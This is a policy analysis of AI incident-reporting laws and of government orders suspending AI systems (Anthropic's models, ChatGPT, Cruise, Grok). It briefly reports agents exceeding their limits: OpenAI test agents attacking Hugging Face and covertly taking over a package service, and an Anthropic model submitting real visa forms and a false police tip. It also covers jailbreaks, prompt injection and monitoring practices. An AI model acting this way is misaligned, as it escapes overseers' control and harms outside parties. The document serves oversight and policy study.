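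The burden is also low. A four-item report takes little time to write, so a company can send it while its engineers are still containing the problem, and smaller developers have few duties. Confidentiality makes it easier for companies to be candid about security flaws that attackers could still exploit. According to a press release on the California State Senate's website, SB 53 makes mandatory the commitments that leading companies had already made voluntarily, so a careful developer is less likely to lose ground to a careless one. The laws were also enacted, whereas California's more ambitious bill was vetoed. California had a working reporting channel six months before the July attack.

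The attack exposed the weakness in the argument about evidence. Legislators would want to learn from such an event, yet the law did not require a report. The public knows about it because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it and OpenAI gave METR access. A system meant to gather evidence before stricter rules should set a low threshold for reports, because reporting burdens a company much less than stopping. Both states instead set the threshold near the level of harm at which they would want the power to stop a model.

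The states also cannot easily check whether companies comply. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Neither act itself gives the office that receives reports a right to inspect logs, question staff or test a model. According to another California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, told Mission Local that passing SB 1047 would have let the state start working on mandatory audits and a duty to prevent loss of control.

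Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The definition that excluded the Hugging Face attack is not one of these. New York's annual report may include recommendations to change any part of its act, but the first report is not due until 2028.

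### Open models and widely used agents

The Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, objects that these laws cover too few of the places where incidents can occur. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that a threshold based on computing power cannot account for AI agents. They would judge risk by how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate. They point out that hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, and that half of the agents people downloaded were designed to work in unconstrained environments.

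Open models create another gap because when somebody runs a downloaded model on their own computer, its developer cannot see what happens and so has nothing to report. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running locally could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself from device to device. The worm changed its strategy as it spread. If criminals released such a worm, the RAISE Act would require nothing from the companies whose machines it infected. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to cover the whole supply chain, with shared standards for reports and cheaper ways to file them.

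Their summary of the law is partly out of date, since it mentions regular audits and conditions under which a developer should not deploy a model, neither of which is in the amended act. This error makes New York's law look stronger than it is, so it does not weaken their objection. Both states also let anyone, not just developers, report a critical safety incident, but the event must still involve a frontier model and meet the same definition. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving less powerful models.

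Extending the reporting duty to every business that uses an agent would produce far more reports than a new office could read. A narrower rule could cover the companies that sell or host agents, which often have the logs. That would help with worms and faulty products, but it would not have changed what happened in July, because the developer was already large enough to fall under California's law. To cover an attack like that one, California and New York would have to remove the requirement of death or injury from their definition of a loss-of-control incident.

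## The US federal government's incident guidance and reporting demands

In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that defines an AI incident. The definition covers internal testing and does not require death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face clearly meets this definition but falls outside California's and New York's. The same month, a White House task force told developers that they must report incidents immediately, although no federal statute appears to require this.

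### What federal law already required

No federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous model behaviour. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company which discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to make it public, unless the case also involves a data breach, harms consumers, affects investors or triggers sector-specific rules.

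Once a publicly traded company determines that a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning important to investors, Securities and Exchange Commission rules give it four business days to disclose the incident's nature, scope and timing and the likely effect on its business. The rule exists to protect shareholders, so if an AI agent badly harms a small charity by wrecking its server but costs the developer's investors nothing, the developer does not have to disclose the incident.

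If personal data leaks, laws in all 50 states require the company to notify the people affected, and some also require it to notify regulators. Federal breach rules cover only certain sectors, such as healthcare and finance. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can pursue a company that conceals known weaknesses or makes false claims about its safeguards. The Justice Department could try to prosecute a developer that knowingly or recklessly let its system commit a crime. Neither power requires companies to report incidents, so officials have to find out about them some other way.

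Operators of critical infrastructure will eventually have a broader duty to report incidents under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022. Poireault (2026) reported in *US* in late September that key details of the rules were still uncertain. Because the duty falls on operators, the government will learn more from it about attacks on power companies than about a developer's failed test.

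### The AI Action Plan and Executive Order 14409

White House policy before the summer of 2026 relied on cooperation. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a federal capacity to respond to AI incidents and a centre where companies could share information about threats. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes these security measures as entirely voluntary.

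Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, turned the plan's security proposals into instructions for agencies. It created a clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity and a voluntary review in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for 30 days before release. The order is mostly about prevention, and it rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so developers can decline to take part. Declining may be hard in practice. Spencer Fane notes that, after a government request, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers.

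Officials had until August 1 to decide which models the review would cover. The White House later said they had finished on time but did not disclose the result, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). In August the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure, narrowed the clearinghouse, known as Gold Eagle, to a filter that sorts vulnerability reports and removes duplicates before they reach an existing platform. These reports describe flaws in software, so officials would not learn from them that an agent had started exploiting one.

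### The visa forms, the police tip and the demand for disclosure

The federal government's first general demand for incident reports followed two episodes that did far less damage than the Hugging Face attack. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model submitted the real form on the State Department's live website. The department received 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. It processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

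In July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months.

Anthropic reported the visa applications to the government itself and disclosed both episodes publicly in October. No federal rule appears to have required it to do either. The State Department found no breach, and Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public.

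The demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in early October, as ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reports. Its name follows a September 29 executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal documents have since used "SI" to mean AI in general, including systems that do not surpass humans.

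A few days before its first formal meeting on October 15, the Force told developers to report incidents immediately and repair any damage their models had done. Its leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The legal basis for this demand is weak. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its October meeting. The demand builds on an accord that Trump signed with leading developers in September, which endorses outside audits and precautions against unintended actions by models. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The Force did not set a penalty either, and Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, describes the threat as "potential unspecified consequences".

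The threat carries some weight because the Force's leaders and their colleagues hold other powers. Andrew Ferguson, one of the four leaders, chairs the FTC, which raised the prospect of legal action over unsafe AI products days after the accord. Anthropic has a further reason to comply, because the Commerce Department lifted its June restriction on two of the company's models in return for commitments that include reporting malicious activity, and it reserved the right to restore the restriction. A model's own mistake on a visa website probably does not count as malicious activity. None of these powers directly penalizes late reporting.

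Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and vice chair of the Force, is designing the reporting process, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Under its charter, the Force has 120 days from its first meeting, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. In mid-November Michael was still working on protocols with the companies, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Until he finishes, a developer cannot know whether "immediately" means an hour after the first alert or a day after an internal finding.

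Faster notification would have made little difference in Philadelphia. Anthropic took about two months to notice the false tip, then at most a couple of weeks to report it. The larger failure was in detection, which a reporting deadline addresses only if it is counted from the incident.

### The November step on liability

By November the Force had turned from threats to incentives. At a closed meeting on November 12, its officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that developers would report critical incidents, according to an administration official who spoke to Eastland anonymously. The official said agencies' existing standards for acting on cyber incidents might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information. The meeting also covered how to persuade banks, energy companies and emergency services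 to report attacks carried out with AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

On December 7, the White House publicly told regulators to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on cybersecurity incidents and to take lawful steps that encourage voluntary information sharing (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). The instruction does not itself give any company immunity.

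Neither step amounts to a safe harbour, a promise of reduced or no penalties for a company that reports early and candidly. The White House can persuade a federal agency to hold back penalties, but its recommendation cannot stop a private lawsuit or a state investigation, such as the one California's attorney general has opened into the Hugging Face attack.

Congress gave companies firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields them from liability for sharing information about cyber threats. Faegre Drinker warned that these protections would lapse on September 30 unless Congress acted. According to *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026), they were still at risk in November, when infrastructure operators asked for a ten-year renewal. Renewing the act would not excuse a developer for what its agent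 did, because the act protects only the sharing of information.

### The ten voluntary practices

The day after the Force's first meeting, the government published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST's centre for AI standards, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but companies that deploy such agents may also use it.

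| Stage | Practices | What they involve |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness. | Limiting what agents can reach, building ways to stop them quickly, setting severity criteria, running drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors. | Watching agents without relying solely on other AI systems |
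| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity. | Keeping tamper-resistant logs, reconstructing what agents did, finding root causes, following a shutdown policy |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming agent activity. | Having executives decide on a restart once they know the risks |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. | Telling victims, and using channels to the three agencies for incidents and near misses |

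Eight of the ten practices apply from detection onwards, so the guidance emphasises response over prevention, the reverse of the usual balance. The ninth is also hard to reconcile with the Force's demand. Within about a week, the White House told companies that they must notify the government, and three federal agencies listed notification as a voluntary practice.

Several recommendations under the first practice would have helped in July. The agencies recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels, whereas OpenAI's agents ran a message board through a package service. They also recommend a strict list of permitted network destinations and a monitored gateway for any necessary access. Finally, they advise companies to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often.

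The document also recommends a written control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, along with technology to enforce it automatically. Such a policy could have ended OpenAI's test on June 27, when on-call staff let it continue. This is probably the most useful recommendation, because it takes the decision away from someone who may be tired, junior or reluctant to interrupt an expensive test.

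The advice on monitoring is harder to follow. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because humans cannot read all the data. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports his testimony alongside experts' advice to combine AI monitors with human oversight and technical controls. The agencies also want developers to work with independent external auditors. Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic object that the companies depend on a few small research groups, including METR and Redwood Research, when they could hire established incident response firms. Those firms know far more about network breaches, but METR corrected OpenAI's account in July by reading agents' reasoning, which is not a standard skill in the incident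 response industry.

Under the seventh practice, a company should verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. A former practice of restarting quietly would be hard to reconcile with this. Johnson adds that senior executives should help decide whether to pause or restart a project, but only after learning the relevant risks. OpenAI's restart on July 7 fell short of this guidance. The guidance at least specifies who should decide, but the decision stays inside the company, and executives with a release date to meet are not neutral judges of whether testing is safe.

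The victims of an incident get less attention. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves them dangerously exposed. This seems a fair but incomplete criticism of guidance for developers, since the agencies do tell them to open channels for outsiders to report incidents and to coordinate with affected parties. However, Hugging Face could not have used such a channel at first because it did not know whose agents were attacking it. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA has since issued separate advice for defenders on containing AI-driven intrusions faster.

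### Control incidents and near misses

A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures. These measures can be explicit or implicit, but the operator must have imposed them to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. The incident may happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

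A near miss did not result in a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. NIST, NSA and CISA treat an action as instructed if the agent obeyed a command that somebody hid in a web page, a technique called prompt injection, or if an attacker trained a hidden trigger into the model. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as the Hugging Face attack was.

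The visa applications are a control incident and probably nothing more. Anthropic had set up a practice form, so the limits of the task were clear even if no instruction mentioned the live website. The model crossed those limits 20 times without anyone directing it to. It did not breach anyone's systems, so this was not a cybersecurity incident in the ordinary sense.

Suppose a company's agent reads an email from a stranger with hidden instructions to send the customer database to an outside address, and the agent follows them. This is a cybersecurity incident rather than a control incident because, although the agent did serious harm, an adversary directed it.

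Finally, suppose a tester discovers that a configuration error has given an agent full internet access for a day, and the logs show that the agent never used it. That is a near miss, because an uninstructed action was foreseeable but did not occur. If the agent had gone online and looked for the answers to its test, that would have been a control incident. By the same reasoning, OpenAI already had a control incident on July 5, when it found that agents had taken over its package service. The hospital triage system that misranks patients fits neither term, because a bad ranking is an error in the assigned task and does not break any control.

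Excluding adversaries makes sense for research, because a model that someone tricked needs a different fix from one that ignored its limits unprompted. It works less well in the first hours of a response, when responders need to stop the agent whether or not a hidden instruction was involved. Investigators may need weeks to find out, so a company that waits to classify an event before reporting it will report late.

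The threshold is also vague, because the agencies do not define "significant" and leave standard severity scores for future work. Until then, each company is supposed to set its own criteria. The press release from NSA (2026) adds to the confusion by describing control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The guidance itself requires no such impact, so a company that relied on the press release could dismiss an escape that stayed within its own network.

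### The argument over safe harbour

Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may describe what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Other developers could use these details to prevent the next incident, but the company's lawyers would like to leave them out because a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to establish what the company knew and when. A company that expects this will send a short, late and carefully worded report, or none.

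The case for protection is strongest for near misses. They can show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing, and people outside the company are unlikely to hear of them unless it volunteers the information. In October, Anthropic reported the visa applications itself, and the White House responded with a public warning to the whole industry. That response may already have discouraged other developers from reporting their own incidents.

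On December 3 the Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors will assess compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. Officials highlighted controls on agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). An honest incident report would describe failures in the same areas. Regulators may be easing liability for companies that report incidents, but those companies still can't be sure how prosecutors will use the reports.

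The objection to leniency is that penalties also give companies a reason to prevent incidents. If reporting an escape removes the penalty for a carelessly built sandbox, a developer can save money on the sandbox and avoid the penalty by reporting any escapes. The people whose servers its agents damage would bear the losses.

How much deterrence a safe harbour gives up depends on how likely officials are to discover a hidden incident. Let *q* be that probability, *F* the penalty for a hidden incident and *R* the penalty for one reported promptly. Leaving reputation aside, a company does better to report when *R* is less than *qF*. If officials discover one in five hidden incidents and impose a $50 million fine for each one discovered, hiding an incident costs $10 million on average. An $8 million penalty for reported incidents would therefore make reporting worthwhile and keep most of the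 deterrent. Full immunity would also make reporting worthwhile, but the company would pay no penalty for the incident.

When *q* is very small, as it probably is for incidents inside a company's own test environment, penalties deter little, so reducing them for reported incidents sacrifices little deterrence. Independent audits and better logs would raise *q*, and the government could then penalize reported incidents more heavily without discouraging companies from reporting. But a company can only make this comparison if it knows both penalties. In October the Force threatened consequences without specifying them, and in November it recommended relief without saying how much, so developers have no firm figure for either penalty.

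The best arrangement would treat near misses and harmful incidents differently. A developer that promptly reports a near miss could be fully protected from government penalties, since there is no victim to compensate and the information is hard to get any other way. When an incident damages another party's systems, prompt reporting should reduce the government's penalty but leave the victim free to sue. Congress could keep the report out of court while allowing the victim to obtain the underlying logs. The White House cannot do that through a recommendation to agencies, and a promise that may expire after 12 months would do little for a company whose lawsuits could last years.

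## Orders that have suspended AI systems

The US government's guidance on AI incidents is voluntary and its demand for reports has little legal basis, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to take two of the world's most capable models offline within hours with a single letter. Other authorities have also stopped AI systems using powers created for other purposes. Italy restricted ChatGPT in 2023 under data protection law, California suspended the permits of the driverless taxi company Cruise later that year, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok in January 2026 under their rules on online content.

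These four cases are well documented and each relied on a different kind of law, but they are not a representative sample. They can show how borrowed powers work and where they fail, but not how often authorities make the right decision. Italy's authority alone has also acted against the companion chatbot Replika, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and Clothoff, an app that "undresses" people in photographs. Withdrawals that companies agree to under private pressure leave little public record.

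| | Anthropic's models, US | ChatGPT, Italy | Cruise, California | Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A report that researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards | A data breach on March 20, 2023 | A taxi dragged a pedestrian on October 2, 2023 | Sexualised images of real people, widespread from late December 2025 |
| Legal power | Export controls | Data protection law | Vehicle permits | Online-content and communications law |
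| Time to order | 3 days after the models' release | 10 days | 22 days | About two weeks |
| What the authority ordered | No access for foreign nationals without a licence | No processing of data about people in Italy | No driverless cars on public roads | A block on access within the country |
| Challenge | A customer's lawsuit, with no known ruling | None to the order; a court annulled the later fine | None apparent | None apparent |
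| Conditions for lifting | Commitments to the government | Seven published measures | Steps the regulator gave to Cruise | Adequate safeguards, with no published list |
| Outcome | Lifted after 18 days | Service back after about four weeks | Driverless permits never restored | Lifted after 22 days in Indonesia and 12 in Malaysia |

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking, while Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, use either model in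 the United States or abroad. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The department threatened the company with criminal charges if it refused, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that a particular export now requires a licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation new rules normally need, and that the department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

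A report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, triggered the order. They had found prompts that got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to repair the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the technique narrow and says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later tested other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code.

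Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but Spencer Fane notes that more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated. If other public models could do the same work, withdrawing Fable prevented little harm. The withdrawal also cut off a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The government's analysis is not public. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When members of Congress pressed him on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is harder to see what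 the emergency was. Kessler also confirmed that the order had no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but a letter of this kind does not need their approval.

The legal basis was untested too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions the department relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The order, however, applied to foreigners from every country.

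A more basic doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The department said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The government's best reply is that those answers allow distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on huge numbers of another model's answers and so copies some of its abilities. But the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By that analogy, the possibility of distillation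 is a weak basis for the order.

Courts have not settled the question. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. No ruling appears to have followed, and the government withdrew the controls a week later. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the statute that normally governs court review of agency decisions, so a company bringing a similar challenge would have to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

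The department lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 it allowed Mythos back for more than 100 US companies and agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*) and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein had warned that barring those employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. On June 30 the department withdrew all the controls, and Fable returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company had also promised to report malicious activity, look for security risks and cooperate on standards for future releases. The department did not define when it might reimpose the licence, and it offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

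Customers had no say in the suspension. Spencer Fane observes that ordinary contracts don't provide for an 18-day suspension, which is longer than the outages that service credits cover but too short to let a customer cancel. Customers could switch to Anthropic's older models, which stayed online.

The order also changed how developers will see the voluntary review of new models. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the order came ten days after President Trump signed the executive order creating that review. Kessler told the House hearing that companies that do not take part now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". An emergency power used as a threat works much like the licensing requirement that the executive order rules out.

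### Data protection law and ChatGPT in Italy

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. Ten days later, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the order would last until the service complied with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a national authority limit processing temporarily or permanently. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so such a limit can amount to a ban on the service, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy.

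The Italian procedure has a safeguard that the American one lacks. The president may adopt an urgent order alone, but it lapses unless the authority's four-member board confirms it within a month (Il Foglio, 2023). The board confirmed the order against OpenAI on April 8, after meeting the company's managers by video. OpenAI also had 20 days to send information in its defence, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

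In the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the authority set out nine measures and promised to suspend the order once OpenAI had carried out the first seven, with a deadline of April 30. OpenAI had to:

- explain to the public how it used personal data in training;
- let people object to that use;
- let people correct false statements about themselves, or have their data erased if correction was impossible;
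- show users a privacy notice before they signed up or logged back in;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data;
- let users opt out of such training, if it relied on its own "legitimate interest" instead;
- ask users for their age and turn away minors.

The remaining two measures, a plan for proper age verification and an information campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines. ChatGPT became available in Italy again on April 28.

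None of the seven conditions concerned the fault that had exposed the data. The breach gave the Garante a reason to examine ChatGPT urgently, and it then used the suspension to settle wider objections to the product. Some of the remedies were also weak, since the first age check relied on whatever age the user typed in. But OpenAI and everyone else knew exactly what the company had to do and by when, which was not true in any of the other three cases.

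The investigation continued after the service returned. In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign (*Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). It accused the company of, among other things, failing to notify it of the March 2023 breach and never running an earlier campaign it had ordered in April 2023.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance, annulled that decision on March 18, 2026, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. It held that the Garante should have handed the file to Ireland. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads cross-border cases. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base in February 2024, after the Garante had opened its case but before it decided it. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of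 Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) says that this procedural defeat is in practice a defeat on the merits.

OpenAI had not asked the court to review the 2023 suspension, so the judgment does not affect it. The court also noted that the GDPR still allows any national authority to adopt provisional measures for up to three months when people's rights need urgent protection. Italy could therefore probably suspend ChatGPT again, but it would have to leave a longer case against OpenAI to the Irish data protection authority.

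### Vehicle permits and Cruise

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then began pulling the car over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

In California, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or operate driverless cars, and the DMV can suspend them immediately if the cars pose an unreasonable risk to the public. In August 2023, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its taxis collided with a fire engine. On October 24, it went further and suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public operation. The order covered only driverless cars, so Cruise could still test with a human safety driver. The DMV set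 no end date for the suspension, but it told Cruise the steps required to apply for reinstatement.

The DMV's two main reasons were that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise met with officials the day after the accident and showed them a video that ended when the taxi first stopped, but did not mention that the taxi had moved again. Officials learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full recording and received it on October 13. Cruise maintained that it had shown them the whole video at the meeting.

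In January 2024, Cruise's parent company, General Motors, published a report on the affair by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The firm found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials. Staff had intended to let the video "speak for itself" and did not point out what happened after the first stop, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. The firm blamed bad judgement and an adversarial attitude towards regulators more than a plan to deceive them. Either way, the DMV went eleven days without knowing about the dragging.

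Cruise later paid a $112,500 penalty to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services. It also agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency because its crash reports had left out the dragging. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. The penalties total about $2.1 million, compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on the business.

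Cruise stopped driverless operations across the United States two days after the California DMV suspended its driverless permits. It later recalled 950 cars to correct their software, lost its chief executive and dismissed about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, before Cruise had regained the permits.

The finding of misrepresentation mattered a good deal here because a regulator can tell quickly that a company has left out part of a recording, while it may need months to decide whether a driving program is safe. Frontier developers also hold most of the evidence about their own incidents. If candour is a condition of keeping a permit, the regulator has grounds to act while the technical questions remain open.

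### Online-content law and Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to alter photographs of real women so that the women appeared nearly naked. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

Malaysia's communications regulator sent formal notices to X and to xAI, Grok's developer, on January 3 and 8. It judged their answers inadequate because they relied mainly on users reporting images after the fact. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia did the same the next day. A 2020 Indonesian ministerial regulation forbids online services from carrying or facilitating prohibited content and lets the communications ministry cut off access. Malaysia's 1998 communications law makes it an offence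 to transmit obscene material.

A government can impose this kind of block without the developer's help by having the country's internet providers stop connecting users to the service. The method is fast but incomplete. Malaysians could get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country, and Grok still answered some of them inside X, which neither country had blocked. The system also ran as before everywhere else, so the order did little to protect a woman in Jakarta if someone in London made a sexualised picture of her and posted it where her colleagues would see it.

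On January 14, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Malaysia lifted its block on January 23. Indonesia lifted its own on February 1, after X sent a letter listing its new safeguards, but warned that it would block Grok again if the abuse resumed. How much the blocks contributed is unclear, because X was also under pressure from several larger markets and had announced the main change before either country restored access.

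Britain and the EU moved more slowly. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act a week later. The European Commission told X on January 8 to preserve its documents about Grok. On January 26, it opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. When Indonesia restored access on February 1, neither regulator had ordered X to restrict the chatbot.

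Both regulators had ways to act sooner. Ofcom can ask a court to have a service blocked, and the Commission can impose interim measures on a platform where there is an urgent risk of serious harm. But both laws are built around establishing a breach and then fining the company, by as much as 10 per cent of worldwide turnover under the British law and 6 per cent under the EU law. Such a case takes months because the regulator has to gather evidence and hear the company. It can examine whether X assessed the risk before releasing the feature, which a block on access does not address. The slower process makes sense for deciding on a fine, but it did not help the people whose pictures were circulating in January. A regulator can use both kinds of measure.

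Italy had tried an even milder measure, a formal warning to users of such tools, including Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff (Garante, 2026). Such a warning may deter some users, but it leaves the tools available to the rest.

### Speed, reach and conditions for return

Licences and permits speed up suspension because an authority can withdraw them without first proving a breach in court, and the company then has to show that it deserves permission again. In June the Commerce Department went further and created a licence requirement in the same letter that enforced it. Even with permits, California's DMV took 22 days to act because it did not know what had happened. It acted eleven days after it got the full recording. Italy had no permit to withdraw but acted within ten days because its law lets one official decide provisionally.

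The orders also differ in geographic reach. Three stopped a system only within the authority's own territory. The American order stopped two models everywhere, although it formally restricted only who could use them. It had this effect because the developer was an American company and had no way to distinguish foreigners from citizens. If the company had been able to check users' nationality more effectively, the same order would have blocked the models only partially.

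Whether a territorial block is enough depends on the harm. It worked well for Cruise because a car has to be in California to injure people there. It also suited the Italian complaint about OpenAI's handling of user data, though it could not remove Italians' data from models that OpenAI had already trained. It is a poor remedy for sexualised images, and useless against an agent that attacks over the internet from a server abroad. None of the four orders required a developer to stop running or testing a model on its own computers, which was the step needed at OpenAI in July.

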